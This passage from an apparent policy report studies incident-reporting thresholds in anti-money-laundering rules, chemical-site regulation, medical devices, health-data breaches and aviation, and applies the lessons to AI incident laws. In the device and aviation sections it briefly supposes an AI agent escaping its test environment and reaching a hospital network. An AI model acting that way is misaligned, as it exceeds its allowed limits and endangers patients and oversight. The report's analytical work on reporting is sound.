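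Inflation has also lowered the $10,000 threshold in real terms, though no one decided to lower it. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports each year since 2014. Members of Congress want to raise the threshold, as Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. Inflation will also erode the $1 billion threshold in the state AI laws, but not the threshold of 50 casualties. At 3% inflation a year, $1 billion in 20 years will be worth about what $550 million is worth today.

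### Crying wolf

Between 2014 and 2023, American institutions filed about 167 million cash reports. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through the government's main database during that period. A fixed cash amount triggered each report, so nobody had to decide whether the transaction was suspicious. Reports that depend on judgement can also become too numerous, in their case because firms fear being punished for leaving something out.

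Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models this problem mathematically for money laundering. A bank examines a transaction and sees an imperfect sign of whether it is criminal. The bank can then file a report, but a short report can't convey how strong the bank's suspicion is. The government uses the reports to choose which transactions to investigate. It fines the bank if it discovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

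Let p be the probability that a transaction is criminal, given what the bank has seen, and I the probability that the government discovers the crime if the bank stays silent. F is the fine and c is the cost of filing a report. The bank files whenever

p × I × F > c

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1% of transactions involve laundering and that a bank's checks correctly classify 90% of both criminal and innocent transactions. Of 100,000 transactions, 1,000 are criminal, and the checks flag 900 of them. They also wrongly flag 9,900 of the 99,000 innocent ones. A flagged transaction therefore has an 8.3% chance of being criminal (900/10,800), compared with about 0.11% for an unflagged one. Suppose also that a report costs $50 and that the government discovers 20% of unreported laundering.

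| Fine for a missed case | What the bank reports | Number of reports | Share that are criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $3,000 | Nothing | 0 | Not applicable |
| $3,000 to $223,000 | Flagged transactions | 10,800 | 8.3% |
| More than $223,000 | Everything | 100,000 | 1% |

In the last row the government has every criminal transaction in its files, but a report tells it nothing about where to look. It could do equally well by picking transactions at random. Takáts finds that very high fines can be worse than no fines at all, because the bank and the government then pay for a system that produces no information. (The full model also includes the cost of checking transactions and lets the government adjust its investigations, which changes the numbers but not this result.)

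Takáts suggests lower fines, a fee for each report, or a period in which banks with good reporting records are safe from penalties. A fee would discourage unnecessary reports, which make the useful ones harder to find. At present, banks pay almost nothing for causing that problem. The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate a more harmful crime more intensively, which increases the bank's chance of being caught.

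### Is it true?

Takáts tested the model against American data. Fines by FinCEN, the Treasury agency that receives the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering fell after peaking in 1999, although estimates of the amount of laundering were roughly stable. FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

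This fits the model, but the evidence is a comparison of a few national trends over less than a decade, and nobody can observe the true amount of laundering. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks, or they may have used the reports to bring charges for other crimes.

Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied Italian banks from 2009 to 2012, after Italy had asked banks to rely more on their own judgement and less on fixed criteria in order to reduce useless reports. They conclude that useless reports probably increased, while banks missed fewer real cases. They inferred the second finding from their model, since missed cases are hard to count.

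*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspected banks filed more reports of both high and low quality. The journal version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), draws on detailed records from the central bank and the Italian agency that receives the reports. This design is the more convincing one because it follows individual banks after a specific event. However, it covers inspections, and an inspector can criticize careless reports as well as missing ones, whereas a fine for missed cases gives a bank no reason to avoid careless reports.

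Evidence from other countries gives further reason to doubt that over-reporting is inevitable. Reviewing earlier work, dalla Pellegrina and colleagues note that after a similar reform in the Netherlands, useless reports fell and quality improved, while the United States had the opposite experience.

Reports can also be useful even if officials never open most of them. The IRS, the US tax authority, says almost 89% of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 had a bank filing linked to the main suspect, and 11.7% began with one. The 11.7% is better evidence that filings help, because those investigations might not have started otherwise. The 89% is weaker evidence because there are tens of millions of filings a year, so many innocent business owners would also have one.

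The mechanism is plausible and American officials recognised it, but the evidence does not show how large the effect is. American policy is nevertheless moving towards Takáts's advice. In 2025 the agencies clarified that a deposit just below $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report, as the National Law Review explained. In 2026 FinCEN proposed a wider reform of banks' anti-laundering programmes. Once a bank has set up a programme, regulators would generally reserve significant action for "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*.

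SB 53 has the one-sided penalty that worries Takáts: a large developer can pay up to $1 million for failing to report and nothing for reporting too much. If a report costs $5,000 in staff time and the state would discover 10% of unreported incidents, then by the formula a developer would report any incident with more than a 5% chance of qualifying. But the state may share a report with legislators and other agencies, and a company may fear that far more than the paperwork. If it counts the embarrassment as a $45,000 cost, the required chance rises to 50%. Embarrassment discourages reporting, as Takáts's reporting fee would, but it is greatest for the incidents that regulators most need to know about.

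A flood of AI incident reports seems unlikely for now, because few companies are large enough to face the penalty. The risk would grow if lawmakers extended the reporting duty to near misses or to every business that uses AI. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by asking for facts that help officials sort the reports, such as the suspected cause and the number of people exposed. In the model, a report can't convey how serious an incident is, but these facts would help it do so.

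### Adding up chemicals on one site

The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012 regulates sites that store dangerous substances. Its name comes from an Italian town where an accident in 1976 released dioxin, a highly toxic chemical. Each substance has a threshold quantity, and a site that holds at least that much must take precautions against major accidents. A site with smaller amounts of several substances uses a sum rule. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the quantities on the site, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are their thresholds, the directive applies when

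q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Suppose a site holds 30 tonnes of one flammable liquid and 25 tonnes of another, each with a threshold of 50 tonnes. Neither reaches its threshold, but the sum is 30/50 + 25/50 = 1.1. Because this is more than 1, the directive covers the site. The operator calculates separate sums for different kinds of danger, such as fire and poisoning.

The rule works for substances with very different thresholds because it adds fractions of each threshold rather than tonnes. Five tonnes of a substance with a 10-tonne threshold contributes as much as 100 tonnes of one with a 200-tonne threshold.

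This would solve a problem that DORA and SB 53 both have, which is that harms below their thresholds don't add up. The bank outage that affected 9% of clients, lasted 110 minutes and cost €95,000 met none of DORA's criteria. As fractions of their thresholds, the three figures are 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95, which add up to about 2.8. An incident that just reached two thresholds and had no other effects would total only 2. An AI attack with 40 casualties and $700 million in damage falls below both of SB 53's thresholds, but its fractions, 0.8 and 0.7, add up to 1.5.

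Legislators might hesitate to write such a formula into an AI law because they would have to defend the rate of $20 million per casualty that the present thresholds only imply. The formula also requires harms to be measured in units such as tonnes, euros or deaths, so it would not work for severity scores, which only rank harms.

The sum rule also has a sharp threshold, at 1, so an operator with a total of 1.1 has a reason to move some of its stock elsewhere. This can improve safety, because moving ten tonnes to a site 50 kilometres away makes the worst possible fire smaller. Dividing an incident report in two has no such safety benefit.

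The Seveso rule adds up the quantities of dangerous substances on a site at one time. It does not add up accidents, so a plant with a small leak every month has the same total as an identical plant with none. Gomez and colleagues cite the directive as a precedent for reporting near misses in industry, but that reporting has to be separate from the sum rule.

### A limit that slides with the number of deaths

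Once a site is known to be dangerous, a regulator still has to decide how much danger to allow. One method is the sloping line on the F/N diagram described earlier, also called an F-N curve. If F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, the limit often has the form

F(N) ≤ C/Nᵃ

C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and a determines how quickly the limit tightens as the number of deaths rises. The table uses an illustrative C of 0.001 per year, or one fatal accident every 1,000 years.

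| Deaths (N or more) | Limit if a = 1 | Limit if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 10 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 50 | Once in 50,000 years | Once in 2.5 million years |
| 100 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10 million years |

With a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, and with a = 2 it must be a hundred times as rare, which reflects a strong aversion to disasters. One can defend that aversion by arguing that a disaster also overwhelms hospitals and destroys communities, or object that a hundred separate deaths are as bad as a hundred deaths in one accident.

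In neither version does the limit change abruptly at 50 deaths. With a = 2, the limit for 49 or more deaths is once in 2.4 million years, and for 51 or more it is once in 2.6 million. A small error in the estimated number of deaths therefore changes the limit only slightly, although a plant can still be just above or just below the curve.

Suppose a plant has three possible accidents, and the regulator uses the stricter limit.

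| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | F(N), including worse accidents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe leak | 2 | 100 in a million | 102.2 in a million | 250 in a million |
| Tank fire | 20 | 2 in a million | 2.2 in a million | 2.5 in a million |
| Toxic cloud | 60 | 0.2 in a million | 0.2 in a million | 0.28 in a million |

The plant passes. If the company builds a second tank with the same risk of fire, the frequency of accidents that kill 20 or more rises to 4.2 in a million, and the plant fails. The curve therefore adds small risks together, as long as they are in the same assessment. If a neighbouring company built the second tank and the regulator assessed it separately, both sites might pass, although the people living between them would face the same danger.

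What the curve adds is frequencies, never deaths. Two fires that kill 20 people each count as two accidents with 20 deaths, even if they have the same cause and happen in the same week. They do not count as one accident with 40. A regulator who wants to limit total deaths can calculate them from the same curve, because the expected number of deaths per year is the sum of F(N) over every N from 1 upwards. For a plant exactly on the stricter limit, that is

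0.001 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 0.0016 deaths per year

This is about one death in 600 years at each plant, so a country with 3,000 such plants should expect about five deaths a year, even though no plant exceeds its limit. The same would be true of AI models if a regulator set a limit for each model and nobody set one for all of them together.

An F-N curve also leaves out accidents that kill nobody, such as a leak that sends 300 people to hospital or one that the wind happens to blow out to sea. Yet such events are among the best evidence about whether the estimated frequencies are right. If a company predicts one toxic cloud in 5 million years and then has two narrow escapes in a decade, its estimate was probably wrong.

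## Medical devices and health records: watching trends below the threshold

Small failures can show that a risk estimate is wrong only if someone counts them. EU law requires medical device manufacturers to report each serious incident and also to tell regulators when minor incidents become more common. The United States relies more on individual reports of malfunctions, and studies of those reports show how regulators can miss harm even when the threshold for reporting is low.

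### Two levels of reporting in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually known as the Medical Device Regulation, defines an incident as serious if it led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. If a ventilator stops because of a fault and a nurse restarts it in time, the manufacturer has to report the failure even though the patient is unharmed. The EU AI Act has a similar definition, but without the words "might have led", so it leaves out most near misses.

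The two laws have similar deadlines, from 2 to 15 days. A device manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. SB 53 has no such rule, so a company's lawyers can cite doubt about what "materialization" means as a reason not to report.

The second level, in Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, has no equivalent in the AI Act. Manufacturers must report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents. The same applies to expected side effects, including serious ones, whose frequency the manufacturer has documented. For example, if a manufacturer has documented that 2% of patients with an implant get an infection, it need not report each infection separately, but it may have to report a rise to 4%.

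A significant increase requires a trend report only if it could also change the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and the resulting risk is unacceptable given those benefits. Casus Consulting's *MDCG working group draft manufacturer trend report form guidance documents* reproduces an official example in which adhesive patches cause skin rashes more often than the manufacturer's documents predict. The same increase might be acceptable if the patch held a life-saving heart monitor in place.

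### Is the increase real?

Suppose a device normally causes 10 minor incidents a month. If the incidents are independent of each other, the number in any month follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k incidents is

P(k) = e^(−10) × 10^k / k!

Adding up these probabilities from a given number upwards shows how surprising a bad month is.

| Incidents in a month | Chance of at least this many if nothing has changed | How often this happens by chance |
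|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | Every 5 months |
| 15 | 8.3% | Once a year |
| 17 | 2.7% | Every 3 years |
| 20 | 0.35% | Every 24 years |

A month with 13 incidents is very weak evidence that something has changed, but a month with 20 is strong evidence. The increase warrants a report if the added risk is unacceptable, even if none of the 20 incidents is serious.

The calculation needs a reliable baseline and a count of how often people use the device. If sales double, the manufacturer should expect 20 incidents a month, and ignoring the extra sales would lead it to raise a false alarm more than half the time. If sales halve, the incident rate per use can double while the monthly total stays at 10. The categories also have to stay the same. If staff start recording "skin irritation" as "rash", rashes will appear to increase. Incidents are not always independent, since a hospital may send a year's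 worth of complaints on one day.

A monthly test can also miss a slow deterioration. If the true rate rises from 10 incidents a month to 13, the chance of seeing 20 or more in a given month is only about 4%, so the alarm would take almost two years on average to go off. But over a full year, the manufacturer would expect 156 incidents instead of 120. Chance typically moves the yearly total by about 11 (√120), so an increase of 36 would stand out.

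The choice of period therefore matters a great deal, and Article 88 leaves both the period and the statistical method to the manufacturer. IPN's *New MDCG Draft Guideline on Trend Reporting* explains that draft guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), an EU expert body, would also have manufacturers define their own thresholds. The draft, MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), came eight years after the regulation. The manufacturer also states the expected frequency against which it measures any increase, so a company that predicts a high rate of side effects can see more of them before it has to report a trend. Article 88 sets no deadline for trend reports.

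Regulators can partly correct for a lenient manufacturer by making their own assessment of a reported trend and requiring the manufacturer to act. The regulation also requires the European Commission to monitor a central database of reports for patterns that may reveal new risks. But minor incidents reach the database mainly through manufacturers' trend reports, so a trend that a manufacturer never tests for may not appear there.

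### Malfunctions that could do worse next time

Under American law, whether a manufacturer must report a near miss with a medical device depends on what would be likely to happen if the same fault occurred again. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives manufacturers 30 days to report any malfunction that "would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury" if it recurred. The report goes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices.

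For example, an infusion pump might deliver ten times the intended dose of a harmless salt solution. The patient is unharmed, but the manufacturer has to report the fault because it could happen again with a patient receiving morphine. The word "likely" has a broad meaning here. UTMB's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition*, from a Texas medical school, counts a malfunction if the chance that a recurrence would cause death or serious injury "is not remote".

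This test could be useful for AI because it separates how likely a disaster is from how bad it would be, while SB 53's rule on deception combines the two. Under the device rule, the manufacturer must assume that the malfunction happens again and consider only the result. An engineer could apply the same test to an agent that escaped its test environment and reached a hospital's network, although the answer would still depend on which network the next agent reached.

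The American rule also requires a manufacturer to investigate each event, so ignorance is a poor excuse for not reporting. The FDA treats information as "reasonably known" if the company could obtain it by testing the device or contacting the hospital. Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that a duty to report must be paired with a duty to investigate.

Low thresholds produce many reports. The FDA now receives over two million a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Of the 4.4 million manufacturer reports in one large study, 65% concerned malfunctions, 35% injuries and only 0.3% deaths, so a threshold set at death would have excluded nearly all of them.

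### Deaths in the wrong category

The FDA routinely reviews every report that a manufacturer or hospital files as a death, but not every report of an injury or malfunction. The agency has therefore added its own severity threshold to the legal one, and this added threshold depends on the reporter choosing the right category.

*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration* (2021) examined how often reporters choose the wrong category. The researchers searched the FDA's device database (MAUDE) for reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 that contained phrases such as "patient died". Reporters had filed 52% of the roughly 290,000 matching reports as deaths. The researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 of the others and found that the patient had died in 23% of them. At that rate, about 31,600 deaths were filed in less severe categories, or 17% of all deaths in the matching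 reports.

Not all of these were mistakes. A reporter must use the death category if the device may have contributed or if the cause of death is unknown, but a malfunction report can correctly mention a patient who died of an unrelated illness. According to ICIJ's *Implant Files*, the FDA replied that a word like "death" in a report does not automatically make it a death report. The study does not establish whether anyone chose a lesser category to avoid attention. Still, a regulator that reads only death reports relies on the reporter's judgement about cause, and the reporter is often the device's manufacturer.

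### Late reports

Reports can also arrive too late to be much use as a warning. A study in The BMJ, a medical journal, compared when manufacturers learned of an event with when the FDA received the report. It covered September 2019 to December 2022.

| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days, as the law requires | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
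| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The publisher's announcement, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, gives a headline figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline, but this includes reports with missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, or 16% of those with usable dates.

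Reports of less severe events were late more often. By the study's totals, 7% of death reports were late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could deal with much of the problem by pressing three companies.

The researchers could not determine why manufacturers reported late. In some cases, a company may have been looking harder for problems, for example by searching old customer complaints for events it had missed. If regulators punished every late report equally, a company that found a hundred old malfunctions in its files would have a reason not to report them. But the device's users would have been safer if the company had examined those records when it first received them.

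### Six million events outside the public database

Regulators can reduce the volume of reports by accepting summaries. The FDA tried this from 1997 to 2019 with its Alternative Summary Reporting programme, which let some manufacturers send a quarterly summary of well-known problems instead of a report on each event. The agency granted 108 exemptions. Jeff Shuren, who ran its device centre, argued in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that summaries let staff review familiar problems efficiently and concentrate on new ones.

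But the summaries did not appear in MAUDE, the database doctors and researchers use to look for dangerous devices. A KFF Health News investigation found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the separate database since 2016. When the FDA ended the programme and released the files in June 2019, they contained over six million events, according to the agency's *Adverse Event Reporting Data Files*.

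For surgical staplers, the public database, MAUDE, held only 84 reports of harm over a period in which the FDA received nearly 10,000 in summaries, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. A surgeon who checked MAUDE would have concluded that staplers rarely failed. The FDA's review eventually found more than 32,000 malfunctions, over 9,000 serious injuries and 366 deaths, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database*, and the agency proposed stricter rules for the devices.

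In the first nine months of 2018, the programme's hidden files took in more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. From 2017, however, the FDA required a public companion report with the total number of events each quarter. The files also included 176 deaths, although the programme accepted deaths only for certain heart valves. Only eight of the 59 deaths that did not qualify appeared to have led to a corrected summary.

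The FDA's replacement programme is open to 87% of device types and accepts only malfunctions, not deaths or serious injuries. It publishes its quarterly summaries in MAUDE, where a summary of 156 events still appears as one report, with a note giving the number. Anyone who counts reports instead of events will therefore underestimate the number of malfunctions, and a company that switched from individual reports to summaries would seem to have made its product much safer.

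EU law also lets manufacturers submit summaries of similar serious incidents, for instance when they have found the root cause, but the regulator must first agree to the format, content and frequency of the summaries. Summaries are a sensible way to handle repeated small harms, as long as they state how many events occurred and people can see them alongside the individual reports.

### Health-data breaches and the 500-person threshold

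American rules on health data breaches require hospitals, health insurers and their contractors to tell affected patients about a breach of any size. These organizations must also tell the Department of Health and Human Services, but the deadline depends on whether the breach affects at least 500 people.

| | Fewer than 500 people | 500 people or more |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the department | Within 60 days after the end of the year | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
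| Public list | No | Yes |

If a clinic discovered on 10 January 2026 that it had exposed 500 patients' records, it had to notify the department by 11 March. With 499 patients, the deadline would be 1 March 2027, almost a year later. The cutoff is sharp, but its effect is fairly mild, because falling below it only delays the report to the government and keeps the breach off the public list.

The rule has no way to combine breaches, so a clinic that sends 30 patients' records to the wrong address 20 times a year never reaches the threshold of 500. But it must log and file all 20 breaches, and an official who reads the filings can see that they affect up to 600 people and probably have the same cause. Under SB 53, the state might never learn of the equivalent AI incidents. A developer could keep a similar log of incidents below the threshold and file it once a year, which would take much less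 work than reporting each one within 15 days.

A hospital has an obvious reason to prefer a count of 499, and some discretion over whose records it treats as exposed. Published tests of whether counts cluster just below the threshold are hard to find. The public list contains only breaches of 500 or more, so an outsider can look for a gap just above the threshold but not for a spike just below it. A hospital that files before it has finished counting may also enter a round number such as 500, which would fill the gap. The department has the figures for both sides of the threshold and could run the test itself.

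### Adverse-event reporting for AI

Several researchers have proposed similar reporting systems for AI. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, compared 11 American systems, covering drugs, vaccines, aircraft, cars and data breaches. They recommend requiring AI developers to report only narrowly defined, severe events at first, and letting anyone report less severe harm voluntarily. Their main reason is that broad criteria would swamp the agency with low-priority reports. They want regulators to review the criteria regularly and expand them as the system matures.

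The worry seems justified, given that the FDA receives two million reports a year. But a voluntary system is a weak way to learn about small harms, and Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that such systems suffer from under-reporting and incomplete information. Trend reporting is an intermediate option that they do not discuss in detail. A developer would have to count minor incidents but would send a report only when the count rose, so a thousand incidents might produce one report.

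Article 88 would need changes to work for AI. Developers deal with much larger numbers of complaints. If a chatbot's users send 100,000 a month, chance typically moves the total by only about 316, so a 1% rise is statistically significant. A rule based on significance alone would produce constant reports about trivial changes. Legislators would have to add a minimum size, such as a 10% increase, or a condition about unacceptable risk like the one for devices. They would also have to require developers to keep counting across model versions, because otherwise a company that releases a new model every two months could reset its baseline each time.

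Lawmakers should not assume that existing device reports will reveal problems with AI. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports about standalone medical software among 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019. There were fewer such products then, but a software error can also be harder to recognise than a broken pump, because a wrong recommendation may look like a doctor's mistake. Both Shuren and an editorial published with the lateness study favour active surveillance, in which regulators search routine health data for problems instead of waiting for reports. AI developers could search their usage logs in a similar way, at least for harms that leave a trace in conversations.

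### Finding a pattern across many reports

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that some harms become visible only when someone combines individual reports, and that many reporting systems were not built to combine them. A rejected loan applicant, for example, can't tell from one rejection whether the lender discriminates.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops a statistical test for such cases. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. If people over 70 are 5% of a health chatbot's users but send 12% of the reports about harmful advice, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.4.

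The group may simply complain more readily, so the test needs an assumption about reporting. Let b be the most by which the group's ratio of reports to actual harms could exceed the average ratio. Then

relative risk ≥ (share of reports ÷ share of users) ÷ b

If b is 1.5, people over 70 face at least 2.4/1.5 = 1.6 times the average risk. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many harms went unreported, but its conclusion is only as reliable as the guess about b.

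The test also has to handle reports that arrive one at a time. A regulator who repeats an ordinary test after every report will eventually get a false alarm, just as the monthly Poisson test gives one about every 24 years. One of the methods that Dai and colleagues use works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 for each group and, as each report arrives, bets that the group is over-represented by more than a chosen factor. The test flags a group if its $1 grows to $290. If the group is not over-represented by that much, the bets do not favour the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching $290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, the chance of even one false alarm is at most 29/290, or 10%, however long the test runs.

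Dai and colleagues tried this and two related methods on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They processed the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. The tests identified men aged 18 to 29 as a high-risk group after between 34 and 111 reports, which would have raised an alarm between 22 February and 20 April. Researchers confirmed the pattern in later studies with more data. The comparison somewhat overstates how useful the tests would have been, because Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis, while an official in early 2021 would have had to pick it from many possible side effects.

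A second trial used 2019 data on mortgage applications at three large lenders, where the true denial rates were known but the complaints were simulated. At the lowest setting, which required over-representation by a factor of 1.2, the betting method raised its first alarm after about 400 to 640 reports on average. Members of the groups it flagged were around 1.7 times as likely as average to be refused a loan despite having healthy finances. When Dai and colleagues raised the required factor to 1.8, the method needed between 4,600 and 16,400 reports. One of the faster methods was less reliable when applicants with poor finances complained most, and sometimes flagged groups whose risk was on average only 5% above normal.

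The test would suit an AI regulator that receives many complaints about one product and knows roughly who uses it. It can detect harm that falls more heavily on some groups than on others, even if every report describes something minor. It cannot detect a persistent problem that affects all groups equally. If a chatbot made every kind of user slightly more dependent on it, each group's share of the reports would stay the same, and only the total number of reports would show the change.

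## Aviation: reporting and learning from near misses

The trend rules for medical devices start from small harms, but aviation also collects reports of events that harmed nobody. Governments must investigate the most dangerous near misses, and pilots and other staff can report any safety problem confidentially to NASA, the US space agency.

### Serious incidents without injuries

The international rules for investigating air accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, first adopted them in 1951. It added rules on notifying and investigating "serious incidents" in 1994, according to the list of amendments in ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024).

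An accident involves a death, a serious injury, major damage to the aircraft or a missing aircraft. A serious incident involves circumstances that indicate "a high probability of an accident". The British government's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004) gives typical examples, such as a near collision that required an avoiding manoeuvre, or a fuel level low enough for the pilot to declare an emergency. Its definition of a serious injury includes any injury that requires more than 48 hours in hospital, whereas California's SB 53 does not define the term.

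*Identification of serious incidents*, by ICAO's Arnaud Desjardin, describes several real cases. An Airbus A321 took off in snow, and several of its air-data instruments failed. Over the next half hour it rolled as far as 90 degrees to the left, and its altitude varied between 5,000 and 14,000 feet before the crew regained control and landed at another airport. In 2022, an Airbus A320 approached Paris in poor visibility with the wrong air pressure set in its altimeter, so it flew too low. An alarm sounded, and the crew broke off the landing close to the ground without having seen the runway.

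Since 2020, guidance in Annex 13 has suggested deciding whether an incident is serious by asking whether it could credibly have become an accident and, if so, how many defences remained between the incident and the accident. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) works through examples.

| Event | Credible outcome | Remaining defences | Result |
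|---|---|---|---|
| A single-engine plane loses its engine over a city | Damaging forced landing | Few | Serious incident |
| The same plane loses its engine over an airfield | Forced landing | Effective | Incident |
| A twin-engine jet loses one engine while cruising | Diversion to another airport | Not relevant | Incident |
| Two planes on a collision course pass within 100 feet before the controller notices | Collision | Few | Serious incident |
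| Two planes on a collision course follow automatic warnings to avoid each other | Collision | Probably effective | Incident |

Under the guidance, investigators should consider the most credible outcome, because almost any fault on an aircraft could lead to a disaster if enough other things went wrong. They should also count only the defences that worked or were still in place. An AI regulator could judge a test escape the same way, by asking which safeguards were still working when the escape ended.

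The definition still leaves a lot to judgement. The Australian bureau reports that some countries had treated the list of examples as a checklist, which ICAO did not intend. ICAO holds few reports on serious incidents compared with accidents, so countries may be investigating too few of them. Annex 13 requires an investigation only for aircraft with a maximum mass above 2,250 kg, so a near collision between two small private planes may go uninvestigated.

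### Confidential reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

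The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA asked NASA to run it so that people would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The system opened in April 1976 and has received over 2.3 million reports. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. NASA's analysts remove identifying details and warn the responsible organisations about hazards. They issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports.

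People who report get limited protection. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
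- the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have become aware of it

The FAA also can't use the report itself as evidence unless it concerns a crime or an accident. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

The protection therefore applies only below a severity threshold. A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway and climbs away in time has a good reason to report the mistake. If the same pilot lands there and seriously injures a passenger, the event is an accident, and reporting it to NASA offers no protection. This seems sensible, because an accident is hard to hide and investigators will look into it anyway, whereas the regulator may never learn of a near miss unless someone reports it.

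### Misclassified errors at Dallas/Fort Worth

The FAA counted near misses against its own air traffic managers, whereas NASA's system doesn't count reports against the people who send them. Controllers near airports must usually keep aircraft at least three miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When a controller's mistake let two aircraft get closer than that, the FAA recorded an "operational error". From 2001 to 2011 it graded these errors by how much of the required distance remained. In category A, the most serious, less than 34% remained.

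Until 2001, the FAA set a target for each facility's total number of errors, and managers' raises often depended partly on meeting it. Mills (2013), in *Incident Reporting Systems*, quotes an FAA official on a manager whose facility had nine errors and a limit of ten: "You're probably going to make sure that nobody reports that 10th one."

Whistleblowers at Dallas/Fort Worth complained that managers were hiding controllers' mistakes. The Transportation Department's inspectors confirmed in 2005 that the facility had for years failed to investigate suspected errors. Supervisors had accepted controllers' word about whether they had made a mistake, without replaying the radar and voice recordings.

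The managers then began to investigate suspected errors but misclassified the results, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008). Between November 2005 and July 2007 they misclassified 52 operational errors and ten cases in which aircraft entered another controller's airspace without proper coordination. They blamed the pilot in 39 of these 62 events and recorded the other 23 as "non-events". Fifteen of the operational errors were in the two most serious categories.

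One method was to choose radar data that showed a legal distance. The facility's three radar sensors could differ by up to 300 feet in measuring the same event, and managers sometimes ignored the sensor that the controller had been watching in favor of another. The inspectors also compared Dallas/Fort Worth with similar facilities over four and a half months in 2007. They found that 8 of its 32 reports blaming pilots (25%) should have been classified as operational errors, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3%) at the other facilities.

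The inspectors concluded that the misclassification was intentional, but they could not establish a motive and found no evidence that performance pay contributed, which weakens the case as evidence about incentives. By then, raises depended on 30 national targets, and one facility out of more than 125 could barely affect any of them. There were other reasons to keep the error count low. The person who checked the classifications reported to the facility's own managers, and the FAA named Dallas/Fort Worth its regional facility of the year partly because of its error count. Two managers also told the inspectors they thought their job was to find a way to avoid blaming the controller.

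A follow-up audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009), found that misclassification was not systemic, since it affected only 3 of the 372 events checked at other facilities. But the sample included only recorded events. Facilities near airports still relied on controllers to report their own mistakes, so the sample missed any errors that nobody reported.

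### When recorded errors rise

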